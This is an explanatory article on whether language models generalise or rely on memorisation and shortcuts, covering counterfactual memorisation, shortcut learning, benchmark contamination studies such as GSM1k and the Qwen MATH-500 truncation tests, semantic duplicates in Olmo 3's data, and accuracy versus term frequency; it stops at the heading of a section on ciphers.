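# Whether language models generalise or rely on memorisation and shortcuts

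## What generalisation, memorisation and shortcuts are

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and people use it to answer questions, write code or solve mathematical problems. Many of these questions look new, in that nobody seems to have written down the exact question with its answer before. Researchers disagree about how a model gets such questions right. It may apply a general rule, reproduce an answer or pieces of one from its training text, or respond to a feature of the question that usually, but not always, goes with the right answer. A model would fail in different ways under each explanation, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it in cases nobody has tested.

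### Training and test scores

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the token that actually comes next in the training text more probable. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A model can make the training text probable by learning general rules or by storing the text, so the training method alone doesn't show which it relies on.

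Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the classic recipe, which is to split the data in two, let developers do whatever they like with one part, and rank their models on the other. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and have become the dominant way to evaluate machine learning models.

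A test score works like an opinion poll. If the test questions are drawn at random from the same source as the training questions, and were kept out of training, the score estimates how often the model will be right on further questions from that source. A model that scores 90% on 1,000 such questions will probably get between 88% and 92% of the rest right. This is evidence of generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. The estimate holds only if the test questions were absent from training and the new questions are of the same kind, and both conditions are doubtful for language models.

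### Two senses of memorisation

Verbatim memorisation means that a model reproduces a passage of its training text. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and measuring the probability it assigns to the rest. If that probability is high, they count the passage as memorised.

This check labels too many passages as memorised. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may supply the name because it is a common placeholder, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. They compared how probable an ending is after its own beginning with how probable it is after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. For the largest models they tested from two open families, Llama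 and OPT, between 55% and 90% of the passages that the older check labels as memorised had endings that are just common text.

The counterfactual sense avoids this problem by asking what would have happened without the item. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training item x as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

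Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on S, and M is that model's score on x. The first term is the expected score on x when x was in training, and the second is the expected score when x was left out. If models score 90% on an item when trained on it and 30% when not, its memorisation value is 0.6. If they score 90% either way, the value is zero, even if they reproduce the item perfectly.

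To estimate these values, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. In the news collection, an unusual announcement printed all in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-options notice that existed in many near-identical versions scored 0.04, because models that had not trained on that notice had trained on other versions of it. The measure can therefore miss memorisation of text that has many near copies. If a test question appears on fifty web pages, deleting one page changes nothing, although the model might fail if all fifty were deleted. A slightly wider definition is more useful for judging test scores. It counts success on an item as memorisation when that success depends on the item, or a near copy, having been in the training data. Hardly anyone can measure this directly in a large commercial model,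 because it requires retraining the model many times.

### Shortcuts and abstraction

A model can also fail on new cases without having stored any answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had sorted the pictures by location and ignored shape. They also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans. It recognised which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

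A shortcut is a cue or partial procedure that gives right answers on familiar cases but fails where the true rule gives a different answer. It still produces limited generalisation, since the network classified pictures it had never processed. A random split between training and test data cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue holds in both sets.

Abstraction is the use of a rule that applies to any objects standing in the right relations, whatever their surface form. For example, if one place lies in a second, and the second lies in a third, then the first lies in the third. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) contrasts such a rule with stored associations. A network may place Paris in Europe because training fixed the positions of Paris, France and Europe relative to one another, but then fail on Kyoto, Japan and Asia if it has no position for Kyoto. This contrast illustrates the concept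 well but is weaker as an argument about actual language models, because they split unfamiliar names into fragments they can process, and a question can state that Kyoto is in Japan. Tests are needed to show whether a model then draws the right conclusion.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to establish

A case is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different range or kind of cases than the training data. The researchers could easily create such cases with the stars and moons because they had made every picture themselves. Doing the same for a language model requires knowing what was in its training text, which the developers of many leading models keep secret.

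Access to the training data would not solve everything. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-3's training data, and in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) they tested the model on artificial tasks such as unscrambling words. They thought these tasks were unlikely to appear in the data but said they could not confirm it "with certainty". A search for exact matches also misses a good deal. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models can piece a memory together from several partly overlapping passages, even if none is a full copy.

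Some researchers avoid the problem by using a small training set. The experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a collection of stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, so a misspelt word is out-of-distribution for a model trained from scratch on those stories alone. However, the result concerns a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, instead estimates, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlaps by no more than 5% with a reference set of unusual images. It bases its argument about closed models on that estimate, which works only if the companies behind them collected broadly similar data. Outsiders cannot check this.

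A distribution covers more than subject matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also includes the prompt format and the scoring rule, and warns that a model can look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its training data. A question may therefore differ from the training data in only one of these respects.

### A worked example: adding two numbers

Addition makes these distinctions concrete. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Consider three ways of adding them.

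- A lookup table holds the answers to 8,000 pairs, chosen at random, and returns nothing for the remaining 2,000.
- A faulty procedure adds the units and the tens but ignores the carry from the units column. For 47 + 25 it gives 62 where the right answer is 72. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carry, so the procedure is right on 5,500 pairs.
- The full rule adds the columns and carries correctly.

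The pairs fall into four groups, with sizes that assume the table covers the same share of sums with and without a carry.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Lookup table | No-carry procedure | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the table, no carry | 4,400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| In the table, carry | 3,600 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Not in the table, no carry | 1,100 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Not in the table, carry | 900 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
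| All pairs | 10,000 | 80% | 55% | 100% |

All three solvers give the same answers on the 4,400 pairs in the top row. Their total scores differ, but solvers that work in different ways can get the same total. For example, a solver that ignores the carry but has stored the answers to 2,500 of the sums that need one scores 80%, the same as the table. A solver that combines the entire table with the no-carry procedure scores 91% but gets none of the last 900 pairs right, so those pairs distinguish the full rule from the alternatives. The 1,100 unseen pairs without a carry then distinguish the table from the no-carry procedure, because only the procedure gets them right.

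Counterfactual memorisation groups the solvers differently, separating the table from the other two but not the shortcut from the rule. Each entry in the table has a value of 1, because removing it turns a right answer into no answer. Every value is zero for the shortcut and the rule, because neither depends on any single pair.

Even correct answers on unseen pairs can come from stored sums. If the table's owner notices that order does not matter in addition, they can answer 25 + 47 by looking up 47 + 25, and will get about four in five of the unseen pairs right. The stored sum is a semantic duplicate of the test question, a training item that looks different but is enough to solve it.

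*Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a similar experiment, which trained a small network on three quarters of all 16,384 sums of two short binary numbers and tested it on the rest. A control run used the same inputs with random answers. No rule connects the two, so the network could fit them only by storing them, and the control therefore shows what pure memorisation looks like.

The evidence is less direct for a model trained on general text. Given some solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit test sums, in two written forms, and found only 17, which is decent evidence that the model wasn't just recalling memorised answers. They also noticed that it often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation,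 but a shortcut would also produce such errors.

A later study found such a shortcut in addition. A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it must produce the hundreds digit, which may depend on a carry, before it has written the tens and units. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed that models predict the carry from the next column alone. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether a 1 carries to the hundreds depends on the units, which this shortcut ignores. The researchers wrote a separate set of 100 sums for each carrying situation. Two open models from 2024 or earlier, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, got the first digit right at least 99% of the time when the tens column alone determined the carry, but only 71% to 86% of the time when the tens digits added up to 9.

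On randomly chosen sums, the same models got the first digit right in roughly 95% to 98% of cases, so the weakness barely shows. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once, made no such errors on three-digit sums but showed the same drop on six-digit ones. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on short sums for four small open models, including Llama-3-8B, so a test made only of short sums would miss the problem.

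### More than one route in the same model

A solver that looked one column ahead and then tossed a coin would get the hard sums right half the time. Mistral and Gemma did clearly better than that, so the shortcut explains where they make errors, but only part of their performance. The rest may come from stored sums or a partial ability to look further ahead.

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) deliberately produced a mixture of the two behaviours. It trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on sums of four numbers, and gave the sums that contained certain fixed pairs a special answer. The researchers stopped training when 62% of the model's test outputs followed the memorised pattern and 38% were generalised answers. Because they chose the stopping point, the percentages are not evidence about ordinary models, but the experiment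 shows that a single network can do both. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of a given performance each behaviour explains than to ask whether a model memorises or generalises.

### Why memorising rare cases can help

Good generalisation can even require memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that images and text contain a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones. In a dataset of n examples, many rare kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all cases, it will probably appear again. A learner that memorised the single example will then do better, provided nothing else in the data reveals the right answer. Memorising an example is useless if it is an outlier or is mislabelled. But one example of a kind is not enough to tell whether it will be useful, so a learner has to memorise the useless examples along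 with the useful ones.

For example, no general rule in English gives "forsook" as the past tense of "forsake". A learner who has seen the form once must memorise it, and can then use it in any number of new sentences.

Feldman also calculates how much a learner's error rises if it does not memorise. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on), about 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind in the sample. A learner that does not fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

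This result concerns a mathematical model. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the idea on real image collections. In ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6. The gap is modest, but the memorised group included mislabelled and odd pictures, which would be expected to improve accuracy less than the average example. Stronger evidence is that 1,298 test images each depended strongly on a single training image, usually one that visibly resembled it. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, cautions that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear whether the theoretical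 settings describe more typical datasets.

Models can also use memorised examples as parts of correct answers to new problems. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained small networks to add up three handwritten digits, using data in which the digit 9 was rare. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results were accurate on combinations that had never occurred in training. A network that processed all three images as a single input did much worse. In a test with added characters that each appeared exactly once in training, the networks could handle new pairs of these characters only if they had memorised the single examples.

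Two-digit addition is different, because one short rule covers all 10,000 pairs, with no exceptions to memorise. Heavy memorisation there would be evidence against a model having learned the rule, whereas knowing spelling, geography or the past tense of "forsake" requires some memorisation.

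## Test questions and their equivalents in the training data

Anyone can download the questions and answers of well-known benchmarks, so they often end up in the training data of language models. Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in the training data. Searching the data can show how common contamination is, but measuring how much it raises scores takes an experiment.

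### How test items enter the training data

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe several ways test questions can enter training data. A program that collects web pages may copy a benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. When developers later fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples), those examples may include questions close to those in a benchmark. Some developers may add test items deliberately to rise in the rankings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also identifies synthetic data as a source. A model that has trained on a test question can pass on its content in new words when it writes exercises for another model.

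Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows that these questions are public, but not that any of the models trained on them. Reddy and Karmakar also gave six models reworded versions of 100 questions. Average accuracy fell by about 5 points, which is consistent with the models relying on familiar wording, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9. With only 100 questions, much of this change could be noise.

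### What filters catch

Developers try to remove test questions from the data before training. The most common filter looks for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, that also occur in a test question. OpenAI searched for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the filtering methods published for nine model releases. Every method the developers named matches text literally, with n between 10 and 20. Only Google, in its report on Gemini 2.5, mentions a filter that compares meaning, and it gives no details.

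Such filters catch copies but not paraphrases. One question in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages that makes in a year. Suppose a web page contains this exercise: "Every Monday and every Thursday, James sends each of two friends a letter of three pages. What is the total number of pages over 52 weeks?" The answer to both is 624 (3 × 2 × 2 × 52), but the two texts share no two consecutive words, so a filter that looks for 13 in a row would leave the exercise in the training data.

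Searches for approximate matches find test questions in the training data that exact searches miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a tool for such searches in very large text collections, lists 36 benchmark items that it flagged and an exact search did not. In several cases, including one about direct and alternating current, a manual check found that the training text had the same content as the question.

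### GSM1k, a newly written twin of GSM8K

Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates a score by writing a new test that matches the old one and comparing models' scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI had published in 2021. Their test, GSM1k, consists of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. Each writer received three GSM8K problems as examples and a required number of solution steps. Other people then solved the new problems without knowing the intended answers, and the team discarded every problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Scale AI, the company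 that produced the test, initially kept the questions private.

The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k is therefore about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier.

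Among the models tested, all available in mid-2024, the worst scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions and sizes of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models dropped, as did several other families, including Yi and Gemma, to a lesser extent. The best models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A score of 70% on 1,205 questions has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of a point or two means little for a single model, but drops across whole families are harder to explain by chance.

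Even the models that scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still got more than half of GSM1k right, which it could not have done by recalling GSM8K answers.

The best models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered more carefully, or because the models were good enough at school maths that memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

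To find out whether contamination caused the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. For a problem with c characters and tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token after all the tokens before it. A high value suggests that the model has trained on the text. Models with higher values did tend to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract calls this number r², but the main text treats it as the correlation itself, which makes the link fairly weak.

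Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was an exception, with one of the largest drops even though it assigned the GSM8K text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that scores solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions reached it through this second model. The Llemma models were also exceptions, because they assigned the test text a high probability but had almost no drop. Their training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without any leak, for example by collecting training data that resembles it or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

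However, GSM1k's new problems are of the same kind as those in GSM8K, so a model trained on thousands of paraphrased school maths problems could improve on both tests and show no gap between its scores. The small gaps of the best models are good evidence that these models did not depend on stored GSM8K answers, but not evidence of how they would do on less familiar problems. GSM-Symbolic, a later set of altered GSM8K questions, partly tests this.

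### Qwen models and truncated maths problems

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that this method improved Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when the rewards were random. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

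Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models only the first part of each problem and let them continue. One problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original question and correctly answered 7, though the opening doesn't mention 2²⁴ or powers. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

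Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a collection released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. These results are very hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, probably with solutions.

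Wu and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning experiment on problems that Qwen could not have memorised. They used a program to generate random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained the model on 700 of each length and kept 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The researchers concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adjusting to the chat format of the questions. The original model already scored much higher without this format.

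The experiment does not isolate contamination completely, since random arithmetic differs from competition maths in more ways than being new. Researchers have since found evidence on both sides:

- Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also completes truncated problems, while the Llama and OLMo models they tested do not. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more probable to the model even as it got worse at predicting the full text. However, MinervaMath was among the benchmarks where its score changed most, and Wu and colleagues had found that it could complete only 0.4% of those problems.
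- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained gains from random rewards with Llama models and with QwQ, another Alibaba model, and argue that contamination alone cannot explain the effect.
- Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo-2. In one experiment with random rewards, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80%, although the average gain was only 4.5 points. Large gains first appeared when the model entered the stage of training in which developers add curated, task-focused data.

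Stored answers to test questions cannot explain the gains on newly generated problems. Familiarity with that kind of problem might explain them, given when they appeared, but Mao and colleagues did not test this directly. Why random rewards help is still unknown. The completion test had already cast doubt on many other studies that reported large gains from reinforcement learning with few, noisy or no correct answers, often using Qwen2.5 on MATH-500. A gain on that benchmark with that model could come from improved recall, so those methods need testing on new problems and on other models.

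### When contamination has little effect

Including test items in the training data does not always raise a model's score. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports experiments on models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with test items inserted into the training data up to 144 times. A few copies raised scores when the amount of training text matched the Chinchilla rule, a standard estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given computing budget. But with more than five times as much text, as many modern developers use, even the effect of 144 copies could disappear.

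Qwen clearly did not forget MATH-500. This may be because it trained on the problems late, since a model can only forget an item if it trains on plenty of other text afterwards. Test questions in the fine-tuning data, near the end of training, would then matter more than those on a web page near the start.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) also found less memorisation than many expected. They made small changes to the prompts of 19 programming benchmarks and measured how sharply the performance of eight models fell, on the theory that a model relying on memorised answers would do much worse when the prompt changed. Defects4J and CVEFixes, which researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data, had low sensitivity scores. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, but it is only weak evidence against training on paraphrases, because a model that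 has trained on many versions of a problem should cope well with small changes.

### Searching for duplicates by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples equivalent to a test question but not identical to it, as 47 + 25 is to 25 + 47. This requires access to the training data, so they used Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish theirs. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the main stage of training and all of the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

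The first step was to convert every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model produces so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers compared each test item's list u with each training text's list v using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. Two texts can score high without being duplicates, since they can share a topic but pose different problems. Even among pairs with a cosine above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

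A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, therefore checked the most promising pairs in a second step, comparing each test item with 100 candidates from each of five training datasets. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked the pairs Flash had flagged. To measure Flash's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Flash correctly flagged at least 96% of pairs that posed the same problem. When the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, it missed 30.4% of duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16.5% for MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

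Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only a small part of the data. But false alarms would make the figures too high. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of pairs, it will flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates for 63% of test items. The recheck should have removed many such errors, but it is safer to count only the closest match for each item. By that count, about 90% of MBPP tasks and 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate. The MBPP result is therefore reliable, while the CodeForces figure depends more on the accuracy of the judges.

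Estimates of contamination also depend on what counts as a duplicate. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, and a well-known algorithm solves both. But a student who learned the algorithm from one problem and applied it to the other would usually get credit for understanding it. Much of what the study calls contamination is therefore close to ordinary learning, since pairs of this type, with the same algorithm but a different problem statement, made up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates that the researchers classified and 43% of those for MBPP. Copies, paraphrases and translations made up only about 27% and 30%.

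Standard filters removed very few of the duplicates. The researchers applied the published methods to the pairs they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages probably understate what filters achieve, because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, and the duplicates they removed could not be counted. But they show that passing a filter is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Even after filtering, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Olmo's developers had used to report the model's abilities. They have since corrected this.

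### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both. Improvement on the half not used for training would mean that the model had learned something more general than the answers it was trained on. They also tested the model on a control benchmark, which measures a related ability, to see how far any improvement extended. Shallow generalisation is improvement on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

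The researchers made duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from a logical outline of clues, so they could generate a new story from the same outline or change clues that do not affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they reordered the clues, reworded them, or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they wrote alternative Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning used in training.

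| Training data | Half trained on | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New story, same outline | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
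| Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Reordered, reworded, new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Alternative solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

MuSR fits the idea of shallow generalisation best. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, while the control score did not change. The gain on both halves shows that the model had not just stored answers. A plausible explanation is that it learned how these stories work. The same program generates them all from similar outlines, so this knowledge helps with any of them but not necessarily with other detective stories. Training on texts that were similar to MuSR items but not duplicates changed accuracy by less than 3 points. The worked reasoning also contributed, since gains were 4 to 5 points smaller when a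 weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote it.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their solutions too different from the original test. The results are also harder to interpret because Olmo's earlier training had already included copies of many of the supposedly unseen puzzles.

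The MBPP results contradict the study's title more directly. Training on alternative solutions to half of the problems raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points and on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, by almost 12. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each score, but a gain that carries over to a related test is not shallow. The alternative solutions seem to have worked as ordinary programming practice. Training on exact duplicates instead raised accuracy by 17 points on the half that the model had trained on and by only 2 on the other, which looks like memorisation.

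### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their role, so the researchers also estimated how common they are in practice. About 40% of the MBPP pairs in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 4 in 10,000. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, trained Olmo-3-7B and two Qwen models on the mixture, and tested them on the other 125 items.

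After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen items was 10 to 11 points higher than for the same models trained without duplicates:

| Model | No duplicates | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

An earlier abstract, on the page *soft contamination*, reported a gain of 13 to 19 points, so the estimate has come down. The Olmo result is the least secure. After five passes there was no gain, and part of the later difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

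It is also debatable whether the rate is natural, because it comes from a beginners' programming test, where duplicates are unusually easy to find. The unseen items had no duplicates of their own, so the improvement on them came from the total amount of MuSR-like text. This text made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one type of murder mystery. The experiment shows that training data with this much test-like material can raise scores on new items of the same test, but not that real training data has raised scores on most benchmarks by 10 points.

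### How strong the case for shallow generalisation is

The claim that the gains are shallow depends on weak control benchmarks. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model's score on a test that hard may stay flat even if its reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so better logic might not help there. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat scores "only weak evidence against transfer". One of the Qwen models also improved modestly on TrueDetective after training on the duplicates. Of the three benchmarks, only MuSR clearly shows the full pattern, and its control could easily have missed a wider gain.

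The researchers also warn that readers could easily mistake their work for a "debunking" of what language models can do. They think contamination makes benchmark gains harder to interpret, but not illusory. They add that singling out Olmo would be unfair, because they could find its duplicates only because its developers publish their data. Companies that keep their training data secret may well have more duplicates in it.

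In practice, shallow generalisation may be good enough for most users if developers cover every common type of task in training. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that filling gaps between familiar examples, however well, may not be the same as handling new kinds of cases.

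## How accuracy changes with distance from the training data

If a model answers questions by drawing on similar training examples, its accuracy should fall as those examples get rarer, even when the rule for answering is equally simple. By contrast, someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply by 23 about as well as by 24, however often either number appears in print. To test this prediction, researchers need many questions that follow the same rule but vary in how common they are, or in how closely they resemble common ones. Searching for semantic duplicates of single test questions can't provide this comparison.

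### Common and rare numbers

In an early test, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used three models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters whose training data is public. They counted how often each whole number appears in that data and compared the counts with the models' accuracy at arithmetic. Their measure is the performance gap,

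$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{top } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } 10\%)$$

which is the average accuracy on questions with the most common numbers minus the average accuracy on questions with the least common ones. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, produced these results:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
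| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

The gap in multiplication accuracy between common and rare numbers is very large, although even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the training data. But common numbers also tend to be easier to multiply by. The test multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, so the most common tenth contained only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10, which are easier than 83 or 97. Accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points, which is harder to explain this way because neither is an easy multiplier. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that other factors may have contributed.

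In the last row of the table, the model converted decades to years equally well for common and rare numbers. This conversion only requires adding a zero, so the result suggests that frequency matters less once a model has a reliable procedure. However, the researchers note that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task.

### Common and rare ciphers

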